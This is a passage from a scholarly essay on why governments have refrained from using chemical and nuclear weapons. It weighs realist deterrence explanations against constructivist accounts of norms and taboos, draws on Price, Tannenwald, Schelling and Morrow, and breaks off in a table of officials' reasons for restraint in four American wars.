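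Richard Price, a political scientist who wrote a book on the chemical weapons taboo, agrees that fear of retaliation largely restrained Hitler. But in *The World's Red Line*, Price (2013) denies that deterrence or military uselessness explains the wider pattern of non-use. He points to scores of wars in which a state did not use its chemical weapons even though its enemy had none.

His best example from the Second World War is the American campaign against Japan. Japanese soldiers fought from caves and tunnels on the Pacific islands, and Brigadier General Alden Waitt called gas "the most promising of all weapons for overcoming cave defenses". Price and Tannenwald say there was no threat of retaliation. If so, G was large and p close to zero, and the United States still did not use gas, even though it was losing many men.

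A realist could dispute the second part. Until Germany surrendered in May 1945, American use of gas in the Pacific might have given Germany a reason to use it in Europe, and Japan could have responded by using more gas in China. I would need to see records of the deliberations to know how seriously American leaders took these risks.

Price also notes that Franklin Roosevelt personally disliked gas and that Harry Truman apparently did not, and he wonders whether the United States would have used it if the island campaign had lasted another year or two. If so, the norm's influence depended a good deal on who was president.

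Price and Tannenwald have a better argument about the armies' lack of preparation. Realists count this as a material reason for restraint, but it resulted from earlier decisions not to prepare. Legal and moral opposition between the wars helped keep gas from becoming a standard weapon, with the training and supplies that would have made it useful. In terms of the rule, the norm had lowered G years before anyone had to decide whether to use gas. A realist who explains the restraint by the low G is attributing to material conditions something the norm partly caused.

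Price and Tannenwald also ask why governments feared retaliation with gas so much more than retaliation with other horrible weapons. Fear of reprisals did not stop the two sides from burning each other's cities or sinking civilian ships. Gas was not obviously crueller. Some soldiers remembered it with special horror, but the strategist B. H. Liddell Hart, who had been gassed, later recommended it as more humane than conventional weapons. Price and Tannenwald conclude that governments already saw using gas as a serious step, so taking it seemed unusually dangerous. Deterrence may explain why Germany did not use gas, but it does not explain why governments set gas apart from other weapons.

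Luck partly explains the norm against gas weapons. In 1899 delegates at a peace conference in The Hague banned shells that spread poisonous gas, and Price thinks they agreed fairly easily because no army yet had such shells. This fits Downs and his colleagues' argument that states prefer promises that demand little of them. But the promise later became harder to keep, and armies broke it on a huge scale in the First World War. The norm survived, and governments renewed it in the Geneva Protocol of 1925, so the ease of the first agreement did not determine how much the rule would eventually restrain states.

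Iraq's use of gas in the 1980s and the attack in Syria in 2013 show that there was a limit to how much the norm mattered to the governments responsible. They thought they had something to gain, and any reluctance they felt was too weak to stop them.

Realists also have an explanation for why powerful countries came to support the ban. Horowitz and Narang (2014), in *Poor Man's Atomic Bomb?*, find that states tend to lose interest in chemical and biological weapons once they have nuclear ones. A government with a more powerful deterrent gives up little by renouncing gas, and a ban keeps weaker rivals from acquiring a cheap substitute. Price partly agrees, since he thinks the great powers' resistance to such substitutes now strengthens the taboo.

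There are reasons to be cautious about this finding. Poor Toulabi, in *The myth of the “poor man's atomic bomb”*, argues that Western governments and experts have long exaggerated how many states had chemical and biological weapons, which makes it harder to establish which states gave them up and when. The United States and the Soviet Union also kept large chemical stockpiles for decades after they acquired nuclear weapons. The substitution argument also can't explain restraint in the Second World War, because no state had nuclear weapons until the war's last weeks.

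## The constructivist reply that norms shape interests

The armies that entered the Second World War unprepared to use gas illustrate the constructivist argument that norms can shape a government's interests. Realists take those interests as given and ask how the government pursues them. Constructivists, who think shared ideas help determine what states are and what they want, object that this leaves out how the interests formed. Before a government can weigh gains and losses, it needs some idea of which losses it could not accept, which weapons a decent army can use and what kind of country it is. Constructivists argue that norms help supply those ideas. Finding an interest behind a decision therefore does not rule out a norm's influence, because the norm may have helped produce the interest.

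Ideas about which weapons are usable can change quickly. Price and Tannenwald note that the atomic bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki caused less destruction than the firebombing of Tokyo a few months earlier. American leaders mostly treated the atomic bombs like other bombs, and the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, later wrote that they had seemed "as legitimate as any other" explosive. Five years later, in the Korean War, officials felt inhibitions about using them. The Soviet Union had tested its own bomb by then, but according to Tannenwald it had little ability to threaten the United States. A Hiroshima-sized bomb would have done the same damage in 1950 as in 1945, so the change must have come largely from how people thought about it.

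Ideas about unacceptable losses also changed. Deterrence theory gives no figure for how much damage a government would find unacceptable. Price and Tannenwald note that a few nuclear weapons seemed enough to deter in the early years, while later definitions of deterrence required far more destruction. Realists could attribute some of this change to the growth of arsenals, but they would still need to explain how governments decide what they can bear.

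### Where interests come from

Wendt (1992), in *Anarchy is what states make of it*, gives the best-known version of the general theory. He accepts for the sake of argument that states live in a competitive world in which each looks after itself, but denies that the lack of a government above them is enough to explain this. A government can't tell whom to fear just by counting weapons. British missiles, for example, mean something different to Americans than Soviet missiles did, because Americans regard Britain as a friend.

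Wendt thinks states learn what they want from each other through their dealings. He imagines aliens contacting the Earth. If they arrive with a thousand spaceships and destroy New York, people will prepare for war. If they send one ship and seem to come in peace, people will probably try to reassure them in return. Each response affects what the other side expects next, and after enough rounds the two become friends or rivals. What each side wants from the other then depends on that relationship.

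States can end up in several kinds of system. In a competitive system, each counts a neighbor's gain as its own loss. In an individualistic system, each looks after its own security and is indifferent to its neighbors'. In a cooperative system, each treats its neighbors' security as partly its own responsibility. Mearsheimer's five assumptions describe the competitive system fairly well, but Wendt argues that this system results from how states have treated each other and that they could in principle change it.

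In *National interests in international society* (1996), the political scientist Martha Finnemore examines how international organisations teach states what to want. She discusses how UNESCO influenced the way governments organise science, how the Red Cross helped persuade them to accept the Geneva rules of war, and how the World Bank changed ideas about what development meant. Decolonisation is a larger example. Finnemore and Sikkink's *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* describes it as an explicit attempt to change the identities of both the new states and their former colonisers. A government that considers itself an imperial power has an interest in keeping its colonies, while one that no longer sees itself that way may find them an expensive embarrassment. But empires had also become harder to hold by force, so realists have their own explanation for this case.

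### Three effects of a norm

Tannenwald distinguishes three effects of norms. The regulative effect limits how an actor pursues interests it already has. For example, a president might want to use a nuclear weapon to end a war quickly but decide against it because the norm forbids it. In the rule from the previous section, this effect appears as N if the president shares the norm, and as part of the other costs, C, if the president only fears others' disapproval. Realists looking for a norm's influence usually look for this effect.

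The constitutive effect shapes categories, identities and interests themselves. The category of "weapons of mass destruction", for example, includes both a small nuclear weapon that would destroy a bridge and one that would destroy Moscow, but excludes conventional explosives that could flatten a town. Such categories affect decisions even in peacetime. One proposal in the 1970s would have generated clean electricity by exploding tiny thermonuclear bombs in underground caverns to make steam. Price and Tannenwald quote Thomas Schelling's recollection that arms controllers and energy analysts dismissed it without argument, on the view that "even 'good' thermonuclear explosions are bad". Some may have had practical objections, but they apparently saw no need to state them.

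A norm can also become part of how people see their country. When asked during the 1991 Gulf War about using tactical nuclear weapons, John Sununu, the White House chief of staff, reportedly replied, "we just don't do things like that."

The permissive effect results indirectly from the constitutive one. By condemning one act, a norm can make others seem more acceptable. In 1991 the American-led coalition against Iraq used no nuclear weapons, but it used fuel-air explosives, whose blast military officials compared to that of a small nuclear weapon. The coalition also destroyed much of Iraq's electricity and water supply, and a great many civilians died from disease and lack of food, clean water and medical care. A small nuclear weapon used against troops in the desert might have killed fewer civilians. Tannenwald suggests that the nuclear taboo made people less likely to question these conventional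 methods.

### How stigma makes a weapon useless

The constitutive effect weakens the realist objection most when it makes a weapon less useful. Wendt's *Social Theory of International Politics* allows for this, since it treats shared ideas as a partial cause of states' capabilities as well as their interests.

Suppose a new weapon gets a bad reputation before any army has mastered it. Legislators are reluctant to pay for it, and ambitious officers avoid specialising in it. Armies don't write doctrine for it, train soldiers to use it, or stock it near likely battlefields. Ten years later a war begins, and a general asks whether the weapon would help. The staff answer, correctly, that it would take months to bring to the front and that the soldiers would not know how to use it. The general rejects it, and a historian who later reads the minutes finds practical reasons for the decision but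 no moral ones.

Suppose using the weapon would be worth 10 to a government with a trained army but only 3 to one with an untrained army. Nobody can retaliate, and the other drawbacks of using it total 4. With a trained army, a government without scruples would gain a net 6 by using the weapon. With an untrained army, it would lose 1, so it holds back even though N is zero. A realist who looks only at the decision will conclude that the norm did nothing, although the government would have used the weapon if the norm had never existed.

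This is a problem for the test of independent force, which doesn't count restraint that occurs because a weapon is useless. If the norm worked by making the weapon useless, the test excludes the norm's own effect and so underestimates its influence.

The best-documented example is gas, which opposition between the wars helped keep from becoming a standard weapon. Price and Tannenwald trace some of that opposition to people who wanted to promote gas. After the First World War, chemical companies and supporters of gas warfare in Britain and the United States exaggerated the horrors of future gas attacks, hoping to win tariffs and protect military budgets. The campaign backfired by encouraging efforts to ban the weapon. At the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, pushed through a ban on using gas first, even though a subcommittee of experts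 had unanimously advised treating gas like other weapons. The treaty never came into force, but its clause on gas became the basis of the Geneva Protocol.

Armies may have been unprepared for other reasons. Gas had practical drawbacks, and tradition-minded officers disliked it. The political scientist Jeffrey Legro emphasises the culture of military organisations. Price and Tannenwald reply that new weapons often meet this kind of resistance but armies rarely abstain from them altogether because of it, so the stigma must have made the difference. That is plausible, but a convincing test would compare gas with new weapons that had no stigma. Price and Tannenwald acknowledge that they did not study cases in which no taboo developed, and that this is a weakness.

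The evidence about nuclear weapons is less clear. In March 1951 a research group from Johns Hopkins University told General Douglas MacArthur, the American commander in the Korean War, that there were many "large targets of opportunity" for nuclear attack. It also found American forces badly prepared to attack them. Almost no troops had trained to use nuclear weapons on a battlefield, and the only way to deliver a bomb was to fly it from Japan or Okinawa. Tannenwald attributes some of this poor preparation to President Truman's reluctance to regard the bomb as an ordinary weapon and his lack of enthusiasm for developing nuclear forces in the late 1940s. So when officials argued that Korea had few suitable targets, they may have been describing a result of earlier inhibitions.

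But the technology was also young, and battlefield nuclear weapons became available only around the end of the Korean War. The United States had about 250 nuclear bombs in 1949, and its senior commanders did not want to use them in Asia when they might need them in Europe. General James Gavin, who thought the United States should have used nuclear weapons in Korea, blamed the lack of readiness on moral qualms and an old-fashioned belief that nuclear weapons were only for large strategic attacks.

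Tannenwald observes that officers who favoured nuclear use tended to think Korea had good targets, while those who opposed it tended to think there were none. She interprets this as people fitting their military judgements to their attitudes. But the same pattern would appear if officers had looked for targets first and then decided whether to support nuclear use.

Three years before making this argument, Tannenwald had written with Price that a lack of readiness did not explain nuclear non-use, because the American military was fully prepared to use nuclear weapons. The two claims are compatible if the forces were ready to bomb distant cities but not to support troops in Korea. But unpreparedness can't explain much of the later record, because by the Vietnam War the United States had thousands of battlefield nuclear weapons and soldiers trained to use them.

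A norm can also make a weapon less useful by encouraging governments to improve the alternatives. Early in the Cold War, the United States relied on nuclear weapons partly because they were cheaper than large conventional forces. It later invested in precise conventional weapons, and by 1991 its commanders could reasonably believe they did not need nuclear ones. Price and Tannenwald attribute this reversal to the taboo. But the reversal is weak evidence for either side because, as Tannenwald accepts, realism predicts it too. Once the Soviet Union could retaliate on the same scale, the United States had good reason to find other ways to fight.

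### The argument and the realist rejoinders

The constructivist argument has four steps:

1. What a government wants depends partly on shared ideas about itself and others.
2. Norms are among those ideas, and they are more than the wishes of powerful states.
3. When officials appeal to a norm or complain about one, they are often describing something that really affects their decisions.
4. By the time officials compare costs and benefits, norms have already influenced some of what they are comparing.

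Realists can answer the claim about shared ideas by pointing out that states want to survive even without a norm. Wendt largely concedes this. He accepts that a state would want to survive even before it met another state, and that one aggressive state can force the rest to defend themselves: "One predator will best a hundred pacifists". According to E-International Relations' *The Thrust of Wendtian Constructivism*, he later argued that states that persistently neglect their real security needs will eventually cease to exist.

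Wendt still thinks that shared ideas affect what governments believe survival requires. A government that considers a province part of the nation may treat losing it as a threat to the nation's existence, while another government with an equally strong army might let it go. Shared ideas also affect how states respond to an aggressor. States that already care about each other's security can defend themselves together, but states that distrust each other may fail to.

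This rejoinder succeeds when a state might be destroyed. Tannenwald notes that in 1996 the World Court found the use of nuclear weapons generally unlawful, but could not reach a definite conclusion about their use in self-defence when a state's survival was at stake. The rejoinder explains much less about wars that a state could lose and survive, as Britain would have in the Falklands and the United States did in Vietnam.

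Realists can also argue that norms shape interests only because powerful states shape norms. Two cases count against this. The United States resisted a ban on using nuclear weapons, and it led the interwar efforts to prohibit poison gas even though, according to Price and Tannenwald, its officials recognised that the country would be giving up a military advantage.

The realists have a stronger case about whom a norm protects and who enforces it. The 1899 Hague ban on gas shells applied only to wars among the countries that accepted it, so it did not protect most colonised peoples. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 lets five states keep nuclear weapons pending disarmament, while its other members must not have them. According to an article for the American Legion (2013), the Reagan administration largely played down Iraq's use of chemical weapons in the 1980s, whereas President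 Obama treated their use in Syria as a red line.

But who created a norm and what it does are separate questions. A norm that powerful states imposed for their own benefit could later change what they and other states want, just as a child whose parents make her practise the piano may grow up wanting to play. Realists who show that power produced a norm would still have to show that the norm had no further effect.

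Another rejoinder is that moral talk is a cover for self-interest. Ruggie, in *What Makes the World Hang Together*, objects that the leading theories treat ideas only as tools for pursuing material interests. But governments often do use them that way. Iraq did not admit using gas until the last year of its war with Iran, and even then it said it supported the general rule against it. After the 2013 attack in Syria, both sides denied using chemical weapons. Price (2013), in *taboo or not taboo 2*, thinks these denials reinforced the norm by implying that a legitimate government would not use such weapons. However, a burglar who denies a burglary shows only that other people disapprove of burglary, and these denials are likewise good evidence that a norm existed but poor evidence that the people making them believed in it.

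Private complaints are harder to dismiss as cover. President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, told advisers that they wanted to get rid of the nuclear taboo. They would have had little reason to complain in private about an obstacle they had invented. Tannenwald separates leaders who share a norm from those who follow it because other people share it, and she puts Eisenhower mainly in the second group. The rejoinder is therefore a good reason to distrust speeches, but it does not show that norms have no effect on leaders who dislike them.

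Circularity is a more serious problem. *Alternative Perspectives on National Security* (Katzenstein 1996) opens with the political theorist Brian Barry's complaint about the "circularity and vacuousness" of sociological approaches to politics. The complaint applies to careless versions of the argument about weapons. If a government rejects a weapon as immoral, a constructivist can credit the norm. If the government rejects it as useless, the constructivist can say the norm made it useless. If the government uses the weapon, the constructivist can say the norm was not yet strong enough. Such an argument fits every outcome, so it predicts nothing. Realism has the same problem if a leader's interests include whatever the leader wants.

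A constructivist can avoid this by committing to an order of events. If a stigma caused the restraint, there should be separate evidence of the stigma, such as laws or public campaigns. The stigma should come before the neglect of training and doctrine, which should come before officials judge the weapon useless. Similar weapons without a stigma should receive more investment.

The timing of the gas case fits the constructivist argument fairly well, because the Geneva Protocol came fourteen years before a war in which armies were unprepared to use gas. The lack of a comparison with other weapons is still a weakness. Price and Tannenwald mention that the countries fighting the First World War would all have benefited from giving up machine guns, but no taboo against them developed. This is evidence that useful prohibitions do not appear automatically, but it is weaker evidence about whether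 stigma keeps armies from preparing to use a weapon.

Price and Tannenwald also decline to estimate what share of non-use the norm explains, because they think it worked in combination with other causes. Realists may find this evasive, but they do make a claim that could be false, namely that governments would have used these weapons more often without the taboos.

### When norms favour use

If a norm reduces the gain from using a weapon, we can't divide the resulting restraint into a share due to the norm and a share due to the interest. But we can still ask what would happen if the norm disappeared. In the example of the untrained army, the government would hold back at first because its soldiers would still be untrained, but it would no longer have the same reason not to train them. After a few years, using the weapon might be worth 10 instead of 3.

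Shared ideas can increase a government's interest in using a weapon as well as reduce it. Wendt emphasises that hostile relationships are social products too. States that keep threatening each other may learn to treat each other's security as a danger. Even a norm of restraint can encourage violence against people it leaves out. When Italy used gas in Ethiopia in 1935–36, it argued that Ethiopia did not deserve the rank of a civilised nation. Price and Tannenwald think that linking the ban to civilised conduct made it harder for advanced countries to use gas against each other, but weakened the taboo elsewhere.

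One norm can also make a leader more willing to break another. A commander who feels a duty to protect soldiers' lives, for example, might decide that refusing to use an effective weapon is wrong. Dolan (2013) argues in *Unthinkable and Tragic* that such conflicts between norms can weaken a taboo's hold on individuals, and supports this with General George Marshall's 1945 proposal to use chemical weapons against the Japanese.

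People sometimes try to change these interests deliberately. In 1952 General K. D. Nichols, one of the Pentagon's main supporters of nuclear weapons, argued for using them against China to show that the United States was willing to use any weapon it had. Tannenwald interprets this as an attempt to prevent nuclear weapons from acquiring a special status. A government can also erode that status without using a weapon, by writing doctrine for it and training soldiers to use it. Colby's "rationally employable" nuclear options could do this even if he wants them only for deterrence. Ideas could also make companies more or less interested in delegating to AI. A norm against delegation might discourage them from building the systems that delegation requires, while a belief that responsible managers defer to the machine might make them eager to delegate.

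## Middle positions and the questions that divide the sides

Some scholars agree with realists that leaders calculate, and with constructivists that shared expectations change the result of the calculation. They disagree about what those expectations are and why leaders act on them.

### A tradition kept up by reputation

In *Nuclear Taboo and War Initiation in Regional Conflicts* (1995), Paul used the word "taboo", but only in a "figurative and loose sense". In *Taboo or tradition?* (2010), he preferred "tradition", because nuclear states have military strategies that call for using the weapons in certain circumstances and have considered using them in many crises. A strict taboo would forbid officials even to draw up a list of nuclear targets.

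In Paul's account, everyone knows what a nuclear attack does to people, so a government that carried one out would badly damage its reputation. Governments foresee this and hold back, and over the years their restraint becomes a tradition. Paul thinks the tradition only partly explains the absence of nuclear attacks on non-nuclear states. Scott Sagan holds a similar view, and his survey with Press and Valentino, *Atomic Aversion*, found that Americans who oppose nuclear use seem mainly to fear the precedent it would set.

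Paul's objection is strong against a taboo in the strict sense but weaker against Tannenwald's version, because she allows that the prohibition is not yet fully robust. A government might also plan for nuclear use mainly to frighten its enemies.

His best evidence comes from countries that attacked nuclear powers. By 1995 he had counted ten significant wars between a nuclear state and a non-nuclear opponent, and the non-nuclear side had started five of them. When Egypt attacked Israel in 1973, Israel had 20 to 25 nuclear weapons by one account. Egyptian leaders confined their attack to the occupied Sinai because they thought Israel would use the weapons only if its heartland was in grave danger. Before invading the Falklands in 1982, Argentina's military rulers considered whether Britain might use nuclear weapons and dismissed the idea, partly because the whole world would condemn it.

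Leaders who risk a war on someone else's restraint presumably expect that restraint, so these cases are decent evidence that a shared expectation existed. They are weaker evidence of what caused it, since the Egyptians were relying on how little the Sinai mattered to Israel's survival, and the Argentines also expected the superpowers to stop Britain.

A tradition based on reputation should also be weaker where leaders care less about their reputation. The Strategist's *Hiroshima, Nagasaki and seventy years of nuclear non-use* (2015) suggests that the tradition is largely a by-product of a stable order in which a few cautious great powers hold most of the weapons. If so, it could weaken as other countries acquire them. *Taboo or tradition?* predicts that the tradition will change under enough pressure. It treats the wider conditions for nuclear use that the United States, Russia, Britain and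 France had recently adopted as a bad sign. None of the four has used a nuclear weapon since, so a government can apparently keep a looser doctrine for years without acting on it.

### A line that everyone can recognise

The economist Thomas Schelling studied how people coordinate when they can't talk to each other. Two friends who lose each other in a museum may both go to the main entrance, because each expects the other to think of it. Schelling called such a solution a focal point. It has to be conspicuous, but it doesn't have to be the best solution.

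Limits in war can work the same way. Suppose two nuclear-armed countries are fighting and both want to keep the war limited. "No nuclear weapons" would be a much easier limit to recognise than "no nuclear weapons above two kilotons", because neither army can easily measure an explosion in the middle of a battle. The two-kiloton limit would also be hard to maintain, because an army that has used two kilotons will see little reason not to use three.

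Suppose one of these countries would gain 2 units from using a small nuclear weapon if the war stayed limited, but would lose 50 if the enemy concluded that no limits remained. Using the weapon is worthwhile only if the chance of the enemy drawing that conclusion is below about 4%. So even a government without scruples has a good reason to respect the line.

Schelling's Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years* (2005), calls the special status of nuclear weapons a convention. By the end of Eisenhower's presidency, the United States could make nuclear weapons with smaller yields than the largest conventional explosives, but people still treated them as a different kind of thing. Another of his examples comes from the Korean War, when the Americans did not bomb air bases in China, on the understanding that Chinese raids started from North Korea. Chinese aircraft flying from Manchuria touched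 their wheels down on North Korean airstrips on the way to their targets. The touchdown had no moral significance, since the bombs did the same damage either way, but both sides kept to the arrangement.

Small exceptions can weaken conventions of this kind, so people who want to keep the conventions may object to an exception that is harmless in itself. In the lecture, Schelling recalls plans to use nuclear explosions to dig harbours and canals. The decisive argument against the plans was that carrying them out would get the world used to nuclear explosions.

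Schelling also thinks the line becomes more valuable the longer it lasts. In 1964 President Johnson said that no nation had used nuclear weapons against another for "19 peril-filled years", and Schelling interprets those years as an investment that a single use would have destroyed. The Soviet Union seems to have invested too. Throughout the 1960s its official position was that a war in Europe could not stay non-nuclear, yet it spent a great deal on aircraft that could drop conventional bombs there. The aircraft would have been useless in the only kind of war it said was possible. The spending is better evidence of what Soviet leaders expected than their statements are, though fear of American retaliation could explain it as well as a convention could.

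The theory has a gap, because the cases of non-use that Schelling discusses all involve opponents without nuclear weapons. Afghan guerrillas could not have answered a Soviet nuclear strike with one of their own. A focal point therefore explains restraint between nuclear powers better than restraint in Afghanistan, where the remaining reason for restraint is worry about later wars, as in Paul's account. Schelling goes further and says that Soviet nuclear use there "wouldn't even have been thought of". That would be a taboo in the strict sense, but he infers it from the lack of public discussion, which is weak evidence of what Soviet leaders said in private.

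### Reciprocity in the laws of war

The political scientist James Morrow has tested a related idea on a much larger set of cases. If two armies each expect the other to spare prisoners, and to retaliate if its own men are killed, both do better by sparing them. If each expects the other to kill prisoners whatever happens, neither gains much by holding back. The same armies with the same interests can settle into either pattern, depending on what they expect of each other.

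Morrow (2009), in *The Laws of War as an International Institution*, uses this point against both realists and constructivists. Realists who deny that rules matter have to claim that fear and self-interest allow only one stable pattern, or that every stable pattern is about equally hostile, which he thinks is implausible. Constructivists tend to write as if the right ideas could support any behaviour, but a pattern lasts only if the people in it have no reason to depart from it. In his theory, treaties help because a government that ratifies one is publicly telling its enemies what to expect.

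Morrow and his assistants examined wars between states from the Boxer Rebellion to the Gulf War of 1991. Each case is one side's treatment of one enemy on one of nine subjects, which include civilians, aerial bombing and chemical weapons. One case, for example, is how France treated German prisoners in the First World War. They rated how serious and how frequent the violations were, and Morrow combined the ratings into four levels of compliance. Of 947 cases, 41% showed full compliance, 32% high and 21% low. In the other 6%, major violations were so common that the rule hardly mattered.

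The main result is that armies tended to behave about as well as their enemies did. In more than 90% of the comparisons, the two sides were within one level of each other. Morrow estimates that these reciprocal responses were 28% to 162% stronger when both sides had ratified the relevant treaty than when only one or neither had.

One side's ratification made little difference on its own unless that side was a democracy. Democracies that had ratified a treaty complied more, while those that had not had the worst record, partly because democracies did a great deal of aerial bombing, which no treaty in force covered. Morrow also looked for armies that kept a rule while their enemies broke it badly and often. Most of them had little ability to retaliate. An army seemed to have chosen restraint in only seven cases, all about the treatment of wounded soldiers. He concludes that the evidence does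 not support the view that states obey these laws out of moral restraint.

There are reasons to be careful with this result:

- The ratings cover whole wars, so they can't show who was responding to whom. Morrow corrects for this statistically, but two armies may behave badly because the war is savage and not because either is copying the other.
- The effect of joint ratification depends on the statistical model. In simpler comparisons the two sides' records were about equally close whether both had ratified or neither had.
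- Chemical weapons have the best record of any subject. But Morrow counted a state as complying if the standard sources reported no use, and assumed that every state could have acquired the weapons.

*Gaming the Laws of War*, Chilton's review of Morrow's later book, reports that about 4% of soldiers from the Western powers held in German prison camps in the Second World War died there, compared with 57% of Soviet soldiers. The Western powers had ratified the treaties on prisoners and the Soviet Union had not. This fits the theory, but Nazi racial ideology would also explain the difference.

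Reciprocity may also involve more than self-interest. The Lieber Institute's *Why Reciprocity Refuses to Die* gives the example of soldiers who are told to treat prisoners humanely "because that's what makes us different". They may be thinking about how others will treat them in return, but they are also thinking about what kind of army they belong to.

If restraint depends on the threat of retaliation in kind, we should expect little restraint towards a country that can't retaliate. This fits the heavy bombing of North Korean cities by American-led forces, since Morrow notes that North Korea had no real capability to respond. But those forces didn't use nuclear weapons, even though North Korea couldn't have responded to those either. Reciprocity with North Korea therefore doesn't explain why the bombing stayed conventional.

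### Norms as arguments

Paul, Schelling and Morrow mostly assume that people know what a norm requires and either keep it or break it. Goddard and Larkin think people also fight over what it requires. A president may believe both that nuclear weapons are abhorrent and that he has a duty to defend the country. People who want a particular policy emphasise the norms that favour it, reinterpret the ones that don't, and try to build a coalition.

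In 1949, for example, the American Navy and Air Force competed for Congress's support for rival nuclear strategies, appealing to the protection of civilians and the right to retaliate in self-defence. On this view, whether the admirals and generals were sincere matters less than whether Congress found them convincing.

Some challenges reject a norm openly, while others accept it but deny that it applies. The second kind can be very effective. Once drones could kill a suspected terrorist at little risk to the attacker, supporters of "targeted killing" could describe the strikes as self-defence that spared civilians, without having to defend assassination.

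Goddard and Larkin worry that the same thing could happen to nuclear weapons. Campaigners often condemn them as indiscriminate and inhumane. Someone who wants to build an accurate, low-yield bomb can agree that weapons should be discriminate and humane, and claim that the new bomb meets that standard. In the 1980s American Catholic bishops condemned nuclear deterrence for relying on "mass slaughter", and the strategist Albert Wohlstetter answered that the United States had moral as well as military reasons to build more precise weapons. The main line might then fall between precise and imprecise weapons instead of between nuclear and conventional ones. Schelling would presumably regard this as a disaster, since the old line was useful partly because it ignored such distinctions.

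This view's weakness is that it predicts very little. Goddard and Larkin call the outcome highly uncertain, and a theory in which people reinterpret norms is compatible with both nuclear use and non-use. The theory could still predict the order of events. If reinterpretation matters, influential people should argue that an act is acceptable, and win support for that argument, before a government commits it. If governments act first and justify the act afterwards, the argument probably had little effect on the decision.

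### Why non-use fits every theory

A man with a broken leg is in a locked room. He would still be there if only the door were unlocked or if only his leg healed. The usual way to test a cause is to ask what would have happened without it. That test suggests that neither the leg nor the door kept him in the room, which can't be right.

Nuclear restraint often has this structure. Under the rule from the section on deterrence, a government strikes if its gain exceeds the sum of the expected damage from retaliation, the other costs and the weight of the norm. If the gain is 10 and the expected damage and the norm's weight are each 12, the government still wouldn't strike if either the expected damage or the norm were removed. Realists who say that fear was enough and constructivists who say that the norm was enough can therefore both be right.

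The opposite can also happen. Suppose the gain is 10, the expected damage 4, the other costs 3 and the norm's weight 4. The reasons for restraint add up to 11, so the government holds back, but it would strike if any one of them disappeared. Each side can then truthfully say its own factor was decisive.

One hard test can do more to distinguish realism from constructivism than decades of easy cases, in which both theories predict nearly the same thing. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the chance of non-use in an ordinary year is 99% under realism and 99.5% under constructivism. If we treat the years as independent, 81 years of non-use should raise the odds in favour of constructivism by a factor of only about 1.5. But if the chance of restraint in a single war where nobody could retaliate and the weapon would have been very useful is 30% under realism and 90% under constructivism,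 restraint in that war raises the odds by a factor of 3.

Such wars are rare. The superpowers had much to gain from disarming each other, but each could retaliate. The opponents that could not retaliate were usually weaker countries that threatened no vital interests.

### Three test questions

A useful case removes some of the other reasons for restraint and leaves the norm in place. That suggests three questions:

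1. Does restraint hold when no one can retaliate?
2. Does it hold when the weapon would be useful?
3. Does it hold when a breach would pay well over a long period?

When no one can retaliate, realists expect governments to break the norm whenever the gain exceeds the remaining costs. Constructivists expect most governments to hold back, and expect their officials either to call the act wrong or not to raise it at all. Paul would expect restraint from governments that care about their reputation and later wars, but a government that expects to be destroyed in the current war has less reason to care about either.

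Fear of setting a precedent makes the answers harder to interpret, because it is a fear of delayed retaliation. Cases where a leader could act in secret could help to distinguish this fear from moral conviction. Secrecy leaves a leader who worries about reputation or precedent with much less reason to hold back, but it makes no difference to a leader's belief that the act is wrong. This test is more useful for gas than for nuclear attacks on cities, because governments can sometimes hide or plausibly deny using gas, but nobody can hide a nuclear attack on a city.

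When a weapon would be useful, realists expect governments to prepare it and eventually use it, while constructivists expect them to refuse even good military options. A researcher also has to check why a weapon is or isn't useful, since stigma may have kept the army from preparing to use it.

More surprisingly, Schelling's theory predicts that defenders of the line will object most to the weapons that are most tempting to use. One example is the neutron bomb, which was meant to kill people with radiation while doing comparatively little damage to buildings. As Schelling describes the debate, opponents feared that its low yield and supposedly "benign" effects would make it tempting to use where other nuclear weapons were not allowed. The Carter administration shelved it. This is some evidence for his theory, though a government gives up far less by shelving a weapon in peacetime than by refusing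 to use one in a war it is losing.

Whether a norm can last for a long period is a different question, because even a strong norm may fail if people have enough chances to break it. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that some government decides the gain from breaking the norm outweighs its reluctance. The norm then has only about a 5% chance of lasting 60 years. Realists should expect a risk like this for as long as the gain remains. They can add that actors who break the norm for profit grow richer than those who keep it, which puts pressure on the rest to break it too.

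Constructivists should expect the risk to fall as people grow up with the norm and stop thinking of the act as an option. If the 5% annual risk halves every ten years, the norm has about a 37% chance of lasting 60 years. So it matters whether breaches become rarer or more common while the payoff stays high.

What happens after the first breach also matters. Schelling asks whether Britain would have refrained from using nuclear weapons in the Falklands if Nixon had used them in Vietnam, and answers that we don't know. Horror at their use might have renewed the convention, or the weapons might have proved effective and become ordinary. A norm that people believe in for its own sake has a better chance of recovering than a convention that depends on an unbroken record.

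In Morrow's model, a state that gains from breaking a rule of war should break it on the first day, because waiting only gives up some of the gain. His later book, *Order within Anarchy*, reports that violations tended to come early. If the same reasoning applies outside war, calculation alone could hardly explain why a norm survives for decades when breaking it is plainly profitable. States might be tempted every year to break a norm against delegating decisions to AI, without an obvious threat of retaliation. Nuclear history offers little evidence about temptations that last so long, because the chance to gain from a nuclear strike usually came during a particular war and ended with it.

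## What leaders said and did when no one could retaliate

If a norm restrains governments, its effect should be easiest to see when they don't fear retaliation. Tannenwald therefore studied four wars in which the United States fought an enemy without nuclear weapons: Japan in 1945, Korea, Vietnam and the Gulf War of 1991. She used minutes, memos, memoirs and interviews to find out how officials reached their decisions.

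If material factors explain everything, officials should argue only about matters such as escalation, the supply of bombs and whether the bombs would work. If a taboo also mattered, some officials should mention it, either as an obstacle created by other people's opinions or as their own belief that the act was wrong. Tannenwald also asked who carried the burden of proof. A strong taboo shifts that burden from officials who want to leave an effective weapon unused to officials who want to use it.

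The test works best on a norm that people still argue about. Tannenwald allows that a very strong taboo could become an unspoken assumption. The records would then contain no discussion of it, just as they would if everyone thought the weapon was useless.

Officials gave these reasons for restraint, or for caution, in the four wars:

| War | Material reasons | Normative reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1945 | Almost none | A few people's doubts about attacking without warning |
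| Korea under Truman | Few bombs, which Europe might need; few good targets; a disappointing result would make the bomb less frightening; risk of a wider war | Horror of the bomb abroad; accusations of racism; some leaders' own revulsion |
| Korea under Eisenhower | Enemy troops were dug in; supply ports were exposed to atomic attack; risk of general war | A "tabu" that the president wanted to destroy; world opinion |
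| Vietnam | Risk of war with China; scattered enemy troops; fallout | Senior officials' belief that nuclear use was wrong; public outrage |
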